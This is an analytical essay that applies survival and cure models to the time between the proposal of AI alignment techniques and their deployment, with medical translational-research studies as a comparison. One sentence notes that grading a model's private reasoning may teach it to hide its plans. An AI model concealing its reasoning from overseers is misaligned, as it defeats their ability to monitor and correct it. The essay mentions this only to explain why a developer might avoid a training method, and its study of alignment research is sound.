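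An analyst can avoid the small early risk set by starting the curve at a later age and including only techniques still undeployed at that age. Six techniques are at risk just after age four. Their curve falls to 0.83 at 4.6 years and 0.42 at 9.4, so their median age at deployment is 9.4 years. This estimate is more cautious for old proposals, but it cannot predict the lag of a new one, and the curve's final step still depends on two techniques.

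### Which clock to use

The full lag suits a planner deciding whether to fund research whose preconditions are missing, because it includes both the wait for the preconditions and the wait for deployment after they are met. For human preferences, the full lag was 4.6 years, with 3.0 before the API and 1.6 after it. For side-effect avoidance under broad coding, it was 9.4 years, with 8.9 before the Codex launch and 0.5 after it.

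The first part of each total reflects how fast models and products developed between 2016 and 2025. A planner with a good forecast of when a missing precondition will arrive does better to add the shorter lag to that forecast than to assume the old wait will repeat. Without such a forecast, the full lag is the safer guide.

The shorter lag is a better estimate for a technique whose preconditions already hold. A new way to protect users' files proposed in 2026, for example, does not have to wait for coding agents to appear. Including the years from 2016 to 2025 in its estimated lag would make adoption look much slower than it is likely to be.

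The main objection to the shorter clock is that hindsight can shorten any lag. Once a technique has been deployed, an analyst can find the last condition that was met and call it the precondition. That condition is often met shortly before deployment, so the remaining lag will nearly always look short. The Codex starting date is open to this criticism because the 2016 proposal illustrated side effects with a robot and a vase, and did not treat coding agents as a prerequisite for the research. The API date is easier to defend because it applies to every technique in the table.

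Analysts can answer the objection by specifying preconditions in advance. For debate, an analyst could have done this in 2018 or 2019, when its proposers wrote that models could not yet argue in ordinary language. That was long before anyone knew whether a developer would use the method.

It may be unclear when a condition was met, even if it was stated in advance. Models could write fluent arguments by 2020, but GPT-4 debaters did not help judges in 2023, while other experiments with model debaters succeeded in 2024. The analyst therefore also has to specify a test, such as the first time that debates between released models improve judges' accuracy on a named set of questions. Someone who doesn't know which techniques were later deployed should decide when each test was met.

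The same rule must also apply to undeployed techniques, which can shorten the estimated lag further. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as a modified form of iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling as another variant, so all three may need similarly capable models. If their clocks start in January 2023 and those of the other older techniques start in June 2020, only side-effect avoidance and assistance games remain at risk by 5.4 years. The median stays at 5.4 years, but the curve ends at 0.30 instead of 0.48, because the three undeployed techniques leave the risk set before the late deployment, which therefore lowers the curve more.

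## Stalled techniques: late, or never coming

Moving the starting date changes how long a technique has gone undeployed, but not whether it will ever be deployed. Five of the ten techniques in the illustrative table are stalled, with no deployment by December 2026. Developers may still deploy some of them, in which case finishing the work is worth funding. Others may never reach a frontier model, in which case money spent on deploying them would be wasted.

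### Two readings of a blank deployment date

The optimistic reading is that observation ended too soon to see these techniques adopted. In December 2021, learning from human preferences was 4.5 years old and still undeployed, but OpenAI made it part of its default models a month later. Developers have offered frontier language models only since June 2020, so even the oldest proposals have had about six and a half years of real opportunity. Nobody trained a language model to debate until 2023. Published methods also remain usable, and better models may remove whatever stopped them. On this reading, debate is slow to be adopted, and 8.6 years is too early to conclude that it has failed.

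On the pessimistic reading, developers adopt an alignment technique quickly or not at all. Three of the four undisputed deployments in the table came within three months of the proposal, and the fourth took about five years. An old proposal also has to beat whatever developers adopted in the meantime, which step rewards failed to do at DeepSeek. When an old idea does come back, the method has often changed so much that its return is little evidence about the original. If an analyst treats every technique that hasn't been adopted as censored, none of them can count as a failure, however long it has waited.

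Both readings fit the ten records. The optimist and the pessimist disagree about the never-adopted share, the fraction of techniques that developers would never deploy. The optimist thinks it is close to zero, and the pessimist thinks it is more than half.

### Labels in the yearly reviews

The Shallow reviews of technical AI safety list research agendas and their recent output. They are the closest thing to a public record of which techniques researchers still work on. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (Gavin, 2023) included an appendix called "Graveyard", which listed debate, iterated amplification, and side effects together with impact measures.

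Most of these entries came with a note on where the idea had gone. Debate was "now called Critiques" and had a second new name as well. Iterated amplification had become critiques and recursive reward modelling. Recursive reward modelling was "supposedly not dead", because OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to use it. Although debate was in the graveyard, the same review also listed a live project at Anthropic and New York University as "debate 2.0", and gave Michael and co-workers' 2023 experiment as one of the project's results.

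The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, separated agendas with no public output that year from those known to be inactive. The Superalignment team's name was now in the graveyard. When a reader asked whether the team itself had gone too, a reviewer replied that the agenda was alive elsewhere in the community. By *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, debate had its own heading and six listed outputs. For most agendas that appeared quiet, the reviewers had also asked people who worked on them whether the review had missed anything.

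Gavin's observation that the live agendas had "changed completely" in five years gives some support to the pessimist. If researchers replace their whole programme that often, a proposal from 2018 has few people left to finish it. But the record for debate shows that part of the turnover was just a change of names. Gavin planned to check again in 2028 and suspected that a couple of agendas would survive this time.

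These labels describe research activity, so they aren't enough to determine whether a technique will be deployed. Debate moved from the graveyard to a live heading in two years but remained undeployed throughout. A technique could also stay on the live list for decades without any developer using it.

### The never-adopted share

A right-censored record gives only a minimum lag, which for debate is 8.6 years as of December 2026. The survival curve treats the record the same way whether a developer will deploy debate in 2027 or nobody ever will. Calling the record "censored" therefore neither hides a failure nor implies that deployment is coming.

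An analyst who later fits a formula to the data can still introduce the assumption that every technique eventually arrives. Under broad coding, the ten techniques had five deployments in 53.7 years of combined waiting. If the chance of deployment is the same every year, the estimated mean lag is 53.7 / 5 = 10.7 years. That calculation includes the waiting time of the undeployed techniques on the assumption that they will all be deployed eventually. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional survival models all assume the event will eventually happen to everyone.

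Medical statisticians needed a different model for diseases that some patients survive for good. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, credit it to Boag in 1949 and to Berkson and Gage in 1952. The mixture model, or cure model, divides the population into two groups:

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S₀(t).

Here S(t) is the share of all techniques still undeployed at age t, and π is the never-adopted share, which corresponds to the share of patients cured. S₀(t) is the share still undeployed among techniques that will eventually be deployed. As t grows, S₀(t) falls to zero and S(t) levels off at π.

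Nobody can tell which group a particular undeployed technique belongs to, but the model gives a probability. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a technique undeployed at age t will never be deployed is

P(never | undeployed at t) = π / [π + (1 − π) × S₀(t)].

In a hypothetical set of 200 techniques, half will never arrive, and the lags of the other half follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten years. This means that a technique that will arrive has the same chance of deployment in the next year however long it has waited. After 8.6 years, S₀ is exp(−8.6/10) = 0.42, so 42 of the 100 techniques that will arrive are still waiting. Adding the 100 that never will gives 142 undeployed techniques, and the chance that any one of them never arrives is 100/142, or 0.70.

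The table gives the same probability for other mean lags and other starting values of π.

| Mean lag of techniques that arrive | S₀ at 8.6 years | π = 0.2 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 10 years | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 20 years | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

A long wait is stronger evidence that a technique will never be deployed if successful techniques are usually deployed quickly. If the mean lag is 20 years, an undeployed technique is still young at 8.6 years. Counting debate's age from June 2020 would make it 6.5 years old and lower the middle figure from 0.70 to 0.66.

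A planner may care more about the next five years than about whether a technique is ever adopted. With the never-adopted share π at one half, the chance that a developer deploys a technique of this age within five years is 10%, 12% or 9% for mean lags of 5, 10 and 20 years. These figures are close because a shorter mean lag makes adoption less likely, but sooner if it happens. The value of π matters much more. With a ten-year mean lag, the five-year chance is 39% if π is 0, 25% if it is 0.2, and 4% if it is 0.8.

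Somebody might conceivably use an impact penalty in 2150, but a planner can count it as never adopted if its chance of deployment is negligible over the period that matters. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a similar use of "cured" in studies of mortality. No patient is immune to death, so the cured are those whose risk has become negligible.

### How long the record would have to be

The ten records are not enough to estimate π and the mean lag, because two very different situations could have produced them. Either many techniques never arrive and the rest arrive soon, or all of them arrive and some take decades. The two situations differ only at ages that nobody has observed yet.

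Maller and Zhou worked out when data can be used to distinguish late techniques from those that will never be adopted. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain that the height at which the survival curve ends is a consistent estimate of the never-adopted share if and only if follow-up can last at least as long as the longest real lag. A consistent estimate converges to the true value as the number of records grows. When follow-up is shorter, a late technique looks exactly like one that will never be adopted, and adding more techniques of the same age doesn't help. Silva-Resende and colleagues add that short follow-up often makes the estimated cured share too high, because late cases are counted as cured.

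Under broad coding, the longest observed lag among the ten techniques is 9.4 years and the longest record is 10.5 years. A deployment that late suggests that others may come later still. Maller and Zhou proposed a test based on this idea. Measure the gap between the last event and the end of the longest record, then count the events in a window of the same length that ends with the last event. If N of the n records have their event in that window, the test statistic is

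α = (1 − N/n)ⁿ.

A value of α below 0.05 counts as evidence that follow-up is long enough. Here the gap is 1.1 years, and the window from 8.3 to 9.4 years contains one deployment among the ten records, so α = 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 and the records fail the test.

The best-fitting exponential model with a never-adopted share puts that share, π, at 0.39 and the mean lag for the remaining techniques at 4.5 years. The best one without such a share puts the mean lag at 10.7 years. The observed records are only 1.3 times as probable under the first model as under the second, so they provide almost no evidence on whether stalled techniques are late or will never be adopted.

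Narrow coding, which counts side-effect avoidance as undeployed, appears to support the pessimistic view. The last deployment is then at 4.6 years, and the curve stays flat at 0.58 for almost six more years. All four deployments now fall inside the window, and α = 0.6¹⁰ = 0.006, so the records pass the test. An analyst might conclude that 58% of techniques are never deployed.

There are good reasons not to trust the test's verdict. It reverses if OpenAI's training against destructive actions counts as a deployment, so the finding about the future depends on a dispute over how to classify that training. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also report that the test indicates sufficient follow-up too often. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) adds that a long flat stretch in the survival curve can be ambiguous and lead analysts to overestimate the cured share.

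A model with slow techniques instead of failed ones produces the same flat stretch. In the first model, 40% of techniques arrive with a mean lag of 1.3 years and the other 60% never arrive. In the second, that 60% also arrives, but with a mean lag of 50 years. The narrow-coding records are 0.94 times as probable under the second model as under the first. Ten records are too few to distinguish techniques that never arrive from those with a mean lag of 50 years, but most planning doesn't depend on the difference.

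Waiting longer would eventually help. Silva-Resende and colleagues describe a rule by Boussari and co-workers, under which a surviving patient counts as cured once the chance that they belong to the cured group reaches 95%. With π at one half and exponential lags, a technique reaches that point after about 2.9 times the mean lag, which is 14.7, 29.4 or 58.9 years for mean lags of 5, 10 or 20 years. An analyst could apply the rule to debate in 2033 if the mean lag were five years, but only in 2077 if it were twenty.

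Doctors consider more than the curve. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend that, before fitting any cure model, researchers ask clinical experts whether late events are likely. In acute myeloid leukaemia, doctors typically consider patients cured after five years, although late relapses do occur. Even with such knowledge, early estimates can mislead. Othus and co-workers compared cure-model estimates at two follow-up dates in each of six cancer trials and found that estimated mean survival could shift considerably in either direction.

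Alignment researchers have no old, finished cohort, but they sometimes know why a technique is unused. A developer who believes that grading a model's private reasoning teaches it to hide its plans has a lasting reason not to train on step scores for that reasoning, and the reason may still apply however far the cost falls. A technique that was too expensive in 2019 has a temporary obstacle. An analyst could give the first technique a higher prior probability of never being adopted than the second, which would be more informative than using one half for both.

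### Dormancy in a three-state model

So far age has been the only evidence about an undeployed technique. An eight-year-old technique with ten new papers a year surely has better prospects than one that everybody abandoned in 2019, yet the mixture model gives both the same probability. A model with three states can treat them differently:

- An active technique has researchers working on it. Each year there is some chance that a developer deploys it and some chance that it goes dormant.
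- A dormant technique can only become active again.
- A deployed technique has finished its lag and leaves the model.

Suppose the yearly rates are 0.1 for deployment, 0.2 for going dormant and 0.1 for revival. Nobody has measured these rates for alignment techniques, so the numbers only show how the model behaves. An active technique leaves that state at a total rate of 0.3 a year, so an active spell lasts 1/0.3 = 3.3 years on average. One such spell in three ends in deployment and the other two end in dormancy, which lasts ten years on average. A technique therefore needs three active spells on average, with two dormant ones between them:

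3 × 3.3 + 2 × 10 = 30 years.

If dormant techniques can be revived, every technique is eventually deployed. If they can't, each technique has only one active spell. A third are deployed, after 3.3 years on average, and the rest stay dormant permanently. The two cases differ only in the revival rate, and their survival curves stay close for years.

| Years since proposal | Share undeployed with revival | Share undeployed without revival |
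|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.67 |

At ten years, about the age of the oldest alignment techniques in the table, the gap is seven percentage points, or less than one deployment among ten techniques. The gap becomes obvious after twenty years, so the present record is too short to show it clearly.

The optimist's claim that developers will eventually deploy every technique is also compatible with very long waits. If the revival rate were 0.01 a year instead of 0.1, it would still be true, but the average wait would be 210 years.

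Knowing whether a technique is active or dormant helps more with short-range forecasts. If dormant techniques revive at a rate of 0.1 a year, a technique that is active today has a 28% chance of deployment in the next five years, while a dormant one has a 7% chance because it has to revive first. Dormancy is therefore evidence against near-term deployment, even if no technique is ever permanently lost. Debate and process supervision never went dormant, so they belong with the active techniques, even if their long records make them look stalled.

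The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that a technique is as likely to be revived after one quiet year as after fifteen, and as likely to be deployed in 2017, when there was no frontier product to put it in, as in 2026. It also assumes that an analyst can see which state a technique is in, but the example rule labels a technique dormant only after three quiet years, so the label always comes late.

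### Closing a record when work stops

Ending a technique's record on the date it went dormant breaks the assumption of uninformative censoring, because dormant techniques are less likely to be deployed than active ones of the same age. In the example, their five-year chance of deployment is a quarter as high.

The three-state model shows how large the error can be. In the version without revival, 68% of techniques are still undeployed at ten years, and two-thirds are never deployed. An analyst who closes each record on the day the technique goes dormant will miss this, because the risk set at each age then contains only active techniques, which developers deploy at a rate of 0.1 a year. The estimated share still undeployed is exp(−0.1t), which falls to 0.37 at ten years and keeps falling towards zero. This wrongly suggests that every technique is eventually deployed, after ten years on average.

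The estimate is too optimistic even if revival is possible, because the true share still undeployed after ten years is 0.61. Closing records early can also hide later deployments. Gavin placed side effects in the graveyard in 2023. An analyst who closed the record then would have missed OpenAI's training of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two years later, which counts as deployment if deployment is coded broadly.

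The analyst can instead follow every technique to the same date and record dormancy as a dated change of state. This preserves the fact that work stopped without treating what happened afterward as unobservable.

### What a revival does to the odds

When research on a quiet technique resumes, the chance that it never arrives should usually go down. The size of the change depends on how much more often revivals happen to techniques that developers will eventually deploy than to those they won't. That ratio converts the odds directly:

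new odds of never = old odds of never / ratio.

For a technique aged 8.6 years, with π at one half and a mean lag of ten years, the probability that it will never be deployed is 0.70, or odds of about 2.4 to 1. If renewed research is four times as likely for techniques that will be deployed as for those that won't, a revival lowers the odds to 0.59 to 1 and the probability to 0.37. With a ratio of two, the probability falls to 0.54, and with a ratio of ten, to 0.19. With a ratio of one, the revival is not evidence either way, so the probability stays at 0.70.

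The absence of a revival is also evidence that a technique will never be deployed. A ratio of four could mean that research resumes for 40% of the quiet techniques that will be deployed and 10% of those that won't. Research then doesn't resume for 60% and 90% of them, respectively, so the absence of a revival multiplies the odds that a technique is never deployed by 0.90/0.60 = 1.5 and raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.78. An analyst who lowers this probability for techniques that come back has to raise it for those that stay quiet, or the estimates will overstate the chance of deployment on average.

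No study appears to have measured this ratio for alignment techniques. An analyst could estimate it by listing every technique that was dormant on some past date, recording which ones revived, and waiting to see which ones developers deployed. The comparison group, techniques still undeployed, would include some that are only late. Some of those will have revived too, so the measured ratio would tend to be lower than the true one. Even a rough estimate isn't possible from the ten-row table, because it contains no clear case of a technique that went dormant and then revived.

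Until somebody collects such data, the best guide is the reason research resumed. A high ratio is justified when the cause of the revival also removes an obstacle to deployment. If researchers return to a technique because a developer's product has begun to fail in the way the technique was meant to prevent, the developer has a reason to use the result. If they return because experiments have become cheap, they may revive hopeless ideas almost as often as promising ones, and the ratio should be close to one. The ratio should also be higher for a training run by a frontier developer than for a paper, since a company seldom spends that much on a method unless it is thinking of using it.

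An analyst should also avoid counting one revival many times. Work on debate in 2026 includes at least eight papers and posts. Dividing the odds that debate never arrives by four for each one would put the chance below one in 20,000, which is absurdly low for a technique that no developer has deployed. The works share causes, such as better models and the known failures of AI judges, and several come from the same team. They amount to one or two pieces of evidence, and they don't show a revival, because debate was never dormant.

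The impact penalty is a better test of the method. Its record in the table is 10.5 years, so under the same assumptions the chance that it never arrives is 0.74. Overman and Bayati's return to it in May 2026 lowers that chance to 0.42 with a ratio of four, but only to 0.66 with a ratio of 1.5. Their version needs much less compute, which removes a real obstacle and supports the higher ratio. The lower ratio is easier to defend for now, because the revival is a single paper and its guarantee needs a harmless baseline action, which an agent working on someone's files may not have.

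## Why remembered revivals mislead: selection in lag data

Any estimate of how often stalled techniques are deployed depends on which techniques are in the data. A list of deployed techniques and their proposal dates leaves out those still waiting to be deployed, and a list of well-known comebacks leaves out the dormant ideas that nobody took up again. Both omissions make adoption look quicker and more common than it is, even if every entry is accurate.

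### Lags traced back from deployment

In *Regression models for right truncated data with applications to AIDS incubation times*, Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991) studied data in which researchers learn of a case only when the second of two events occurs, then look up the date of the first. Statisticians call such data right-truncated. Debate has a right-censored record, which stays in the dataset with a minimum lag, whereas a right-truncated dataset would have no record of it.

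Suppose that developers eventually deploy every technique, that lags are exponential with a mean of five years, and that researchers propose 100 techniques on each of three dates. For techniques observed for τ years, the average lag of those already deployed is

5 − τ × exp(−τ/5) / [1 − exp(−τ/5)].

With τ = 2, this is 5 − 2 × 0.670/0.330 = 0.9 years.

| Proposed | Years observed by December 2026 | Deployed, out of 100 | Average lag of those deployed |
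|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 10.5 | 88 | 3.5 years |
| December 2021 | 5 | 63 | 2.1 years |
| December 2024 | 2 | 33 | 0.9 years |

Adoption seems to have become almost four times as fast, although the chance of deployment in any given year never changed. A technique proposed in December 2024 can't yet have a lag longer than two years, so the data include only those recent techniques that were adopted quickly.

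Grouping techniques by year of deployment includes old proposals as well as new ones, but the lags still look too short if the field is growing. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* explains that truncation shortens observed delays most when an epidemic is growing, because many recent cases with long delays are still missing. If the number of alignment proposals doubled every three and a half years, most techniques at any time would be young, including most of those being deployed. After a long period of such growth, techniques deployed in any one year would have an average lag of about 2.5 years, half the true average.

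Truncation probably doesn't explain why developers deployed three techniques in the ten-row table within three months of publication. If true lags averaged five years, the chance that three techniques of the same ages, all deployed by December 2026, would all have been that quick is about 1 in 650. Adoption may have become faster. Developers may also have begun to publish techniques only when they were about to use them or had already done so, as OpenAI did with deliberative alignment. In that case, the lag leaves out the work done before publication.

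### The correction from AIDS research

Researchers faced the same problem in the 1980s when measuring the time from HIV infection to AIDS. Lui, Lawrence and colleagues (1986), in *A model-based approach for estimating the mean incubation period*, used patients infected by blood transfusions, because the transfusion date gave the date of infection. But nobody knew how many people had been infected by transfusions. A patient entered the data only after developing AIDS, so people with long incubation periods were missing.

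Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric analysis of truncated survival-data, with application to AIDS*, solved part of the problem by measuring time backwards from diagnosis. This turns right truncation into delayed entry, which standard survival methods can handle. The calculation works down from the longest observed lag, and at each lag it uses only the cases observed long enough to have shown a lag of that length.

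Here is a small invented example with lags in whole years and observation ending in 2026.

| Proposed | Deployed after 1 year | Deployed after 2 years | Deployed after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | Too early to know |
| 2025 | 4 | Too early to know | Too early to know |

Half of the 24 deployed techniques took one year, and the average lag is 1.7 years. The correction works as follows:

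1. Only techniques from 2023 could have shown a lag of three years. Four of those 12 did, so two-thirds took two years or less.
2. Techniques from 2023 and 2024 could have shown a lag of two years. Of the 16 deployed within two years, eight took the full two, so half took one year.
3. The share that took one year is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

One-third of the techniques took each length of time, and the corrected average is two years.

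The correction applies only to techniques deployed within three years of being proposed. The table would look the same whether researchers had proposed 12 techniques in each year or 100. With 100, another 88 from 2023 would still be waiting, and some might never be deployed. We therefore can't use deployed techniques alone to estimate what share of techniques is never adopted, or how many lags exceed the longest period of observation. Kalbfleisch and Lawless had the same difficulty estimating the total number of people infected and the percentiles of the incubation period in their 1989 paper on the transfusion data.

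An analyst can fill the gap by assuming a formula for the lags, but the result depends heavily on the formula. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, used 304 people with COVID-19 who had died by 5 April 2020. Their average time from first symptoms to death was 7.1 days. After allowing for truncation, the estimated true average from one type of model was 19 to 36 days, depending on how the researchers fitted it. Across all the models, the estimated share of eventual deaths occurring more than 30 days after first symptoms ranged from 21% to 88%, compared with 2% in the sample. Some models gave fairly similar estimates for shorter delays but very different estimates for longer ones.

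The correction also needs enough old cases. Seaman and colleagues ended one of their estimates at 31 days because few people in the sample had fallen ill earlier than that. The four undisputed deployments in the ten-row table are far too few. Of these, only learning from human preferences is old enough for a lag of 4.6 years to have been observed. Its lag was 4.6 years, so the calculation puts every lag at 4.6 years.

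### Lists of comebacks

Lists of revived techniques are truncated too, because a technique is listed only once it revives. Suppose 100 techniques went dormant at the end of 2019 and dormant techniques revive at a rate of 0.1 a year, so the average dormancy lasts ten years. By the end of 2026 about 50 will have revived, after an average of 3.1 years. Someone who saw only those 50 might conclude that neglected ideas usually come back in about three years. If half of the 100 techniques could never revive, the list would have about 25 entries with the same average, and a reader could not tell from it that the other half existed.

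Lists of comebacks also exaggerate how often dormant techniques reach deployment. Suppose researchers revived 50 of 100 dormant techniques and developers deployed five of those 50. The deployment rate would be 10% among revived techniques but 5% among all dormant techniques. Someone who remembered only the five deployed techniques would see a rate of 100%.

People can also remember revivals that never happened, as they have with debate and process supervision. Ke and colleagues computed their beauty coefficient for every paper in their databases, including those that were never revived, so that they didn't have to rely on reputation.

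### Two ways of measuring delay in medicine

Medical researchers have measured delays both backward from successful treatments and forward from early claims. In one of the studies behind the familiar 17-year figure, Grant and co-workers traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of research papers. Morris and colleagues report that the four generations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, 21 for intravenous feeding and 17 for the other three. All five were already known to be advances, so the study couldn't show how many similar lines of research had produced none.

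In 2008, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and co-workers likewise started with treatments whose papers had over 1,000 citations and traced each back to its first description. The median delay from first description to highly cited paper was 24 years, and the middle half of the delays ran from 14 to 44 years.

Backward-looking studies can also miss the longest delays. Morris and colleagues suggest that several estimates may have settled around 17 years because citation indexes, other records and people's memories don't go back far enough. This would make the lag for successful research look shorter than it was.

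In 2003, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis had looked forward instead, in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003). They found 101 articles from 1979 to 1983, in six major basic-science journals, that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then checked what had become of each by October 2002:

| Stage reached | Number of the 101 claims |
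|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| Extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

If the median delay for all promising claims were 17 years and their lags were exponential, about 58 of the 101 should have reached use after 21 years, roughly the average follow-up. Only five had a licence. This is compatible with the 24-year median because that median covers only research that succeeded, while the five licences are out of everything that looked promising at the start. The 2008 paper opens by referring to the earlier result, according to *The life cycle of translational research* (2008), a post on the medical blog Respectful Insolence.

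The 2003 study also comes closest to providing evidence on late revivals. Technologies with no published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to be tested in people afterwards. A list of famous late successes couldn't have shown this, because it would have left out the technologies that were never tested in people. The strongest predictor of human testing was a link to industry. When an author worked for a company, testing came about eight times as fast (95% interval: 3 to 19 times).

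Even a forward-looking study gives a misleading rate if its readers change the denominator. Lovell-Badge (2013), in *How to distort 0.004% of the statistics*, traced a claim that only 0.004% of animal experiments directly benefit human health to a commentary on the 2003 study. That study found one widely used treatment among 101 promising claims, or about 1%. Getting 0.004% requires dividing by about 25,000, apparently the number of articles the researchers screened, most of which had promised no treatment.

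### Newer medical cohorts

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) followed 367 treatments from their first animal study. Of the 281 whose first study was more than ten years old, 50% had reached a human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. The researchers couldn't estimate a median delay for all the treatments from their survival curves, because fewer than half had reached even a human study. Among the treatments that reached each stage, the median delay was five years to a human study, seven to a randomised trial and ten to approval.

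The paper's abstract gives these last three figures without mentioning that they cover only approved treatments. A reader could easily mistake ten years for the usual wait for approval, although 95% of the older treatments hadn't been approved. The treatments also came from published reviews of research on particular diseases, so the list may omit ideas too obscure for anyone to review.

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, September 2026) covers 1,257 small-animal studies of treatments for acute injuries, published from 1990 to 2010. About 20% of the studies had led to human trials. The researchers concluded that 3.6% of new treatments succeed with regulators, but they based that figure on three successes among 83 drugs, all from the studies that had led to trials. The success rate would be lower among all the treatments tested in animals.

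The figure also depends on what counts as a success, a choice much like the one between narrow and broad coding. The three drugs were new and won approval for the injury the animal studies had examined. Four more won approval for the same injury with some qualification, such as having followed an earlier drug. Another 29 won approval for a different condition. Counting all 36 as successes raises the rate from 3.6% to 43%.

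### A cohort of alignment techniques

The same design would work for alignment:

1. Choose a year and a source from that time, such as a conference's proceedings or a forum's archive.
2. Write a rule for what counts as a proposed technique. Have two people apply it to the whole source without looking up what happened later.
3. Search developers' documents for every technique on the list, up to one common date.
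4. Record when each technique first reached new research after a gap, near-frontier training and frontier deployment. Repeat the search at fixed intervals.

A forward-looking study can produce its first results without a ten-year wait. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and co-workers chose claims that were already about two decades old, but their study was still forward-looking because they selected the claims without regard to the outcome.

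Techniques proposed in 2018 would be a good cohort to start with. They include debate, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and relative reachability, and no developer has documented deploying any of these mechanisms. But these four come to mind because people still remember them. Even if they were a random sample, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no deployments among them if developers had used 53% of such techniques since then. The cohort also needs the forgotten proposals, some of which may have been deployed under another name.

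Gavin's 2023 review of research agendas is a contemporaneous source, but it covers only agendas that people were working on or remembered in 2023. An agenda from 2018 that everybody had forgotten by then would be missing, so long-lived agendas are overrepresented. An analyst can still follow the listed agendas from 2023 onwards, using delayed entry for the older ones. That would measure how likely developers are to deploy an agenda that has already survived for some years, which is more useful for funding existing work than for choosing between new ideas.

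A cohort could show how often dormant techniques come back and reach deployment, but it would have to be fairly large. Even with five licences among 101 claims, the 95% interval for the share licensed runs from 2% to 11%. Combining several years of proposals would narrow the interval but would mix techniques that faced very different models and products.

### Where medicine is a poor guide

A new drug must pass clinical trials and be licensed before it can be sold. In two studies listed by Morris and colleagues, the time from the start of clinical testing to US marketing approval was 8.2 and 7.5 years. An AI developer can use a technique in its next training run without a comparable licence or years of trials. Alignment lags can therefore be much shorter, and the cutoff of 10 to 12 years for medical technologies shouldn't be applied to alignment techniques.

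Drug success rates may not apply to alignment techniques either. Many drugs fail because a trial shows that they are ineffective or harmful. A developer can deploy an alignment technique on much weaker evidence, so a higher adoption rate wouldn't mean that alignment research produces better ideas. Even in medicine, treatments can fail to advance for reasons other than quality. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human trials had worked about as well in animals as the rest.

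Alignment techniques also have fewer potential adopters than medicines. Many doctors and hospitals decide whether to use a medicine, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. One company's decision can end a technique's lag, and a change in its training methods can end or prolong several lags at once. Survival methods usually treat records as independent, so they would overstate the precision of estimates from an alignment cohort.

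Industry links may also predict adoption less well in alignment than in medicine. In the 2003 cohort, a company author was a sign that someone with the means to develop a treatment was interested in it. AI developers produce much alignment research themselves, including research they haven't used, such as OpenAI's original work on debate.

Finally, regulators publish drug approvals, so a medical researcher can find out whether and when a treatment was licensed. AI developers choose what to disclose about training, so a cohort study of alignment techniques would miss undocumented deployments and underestimate the adoption rate by an unknown amount.
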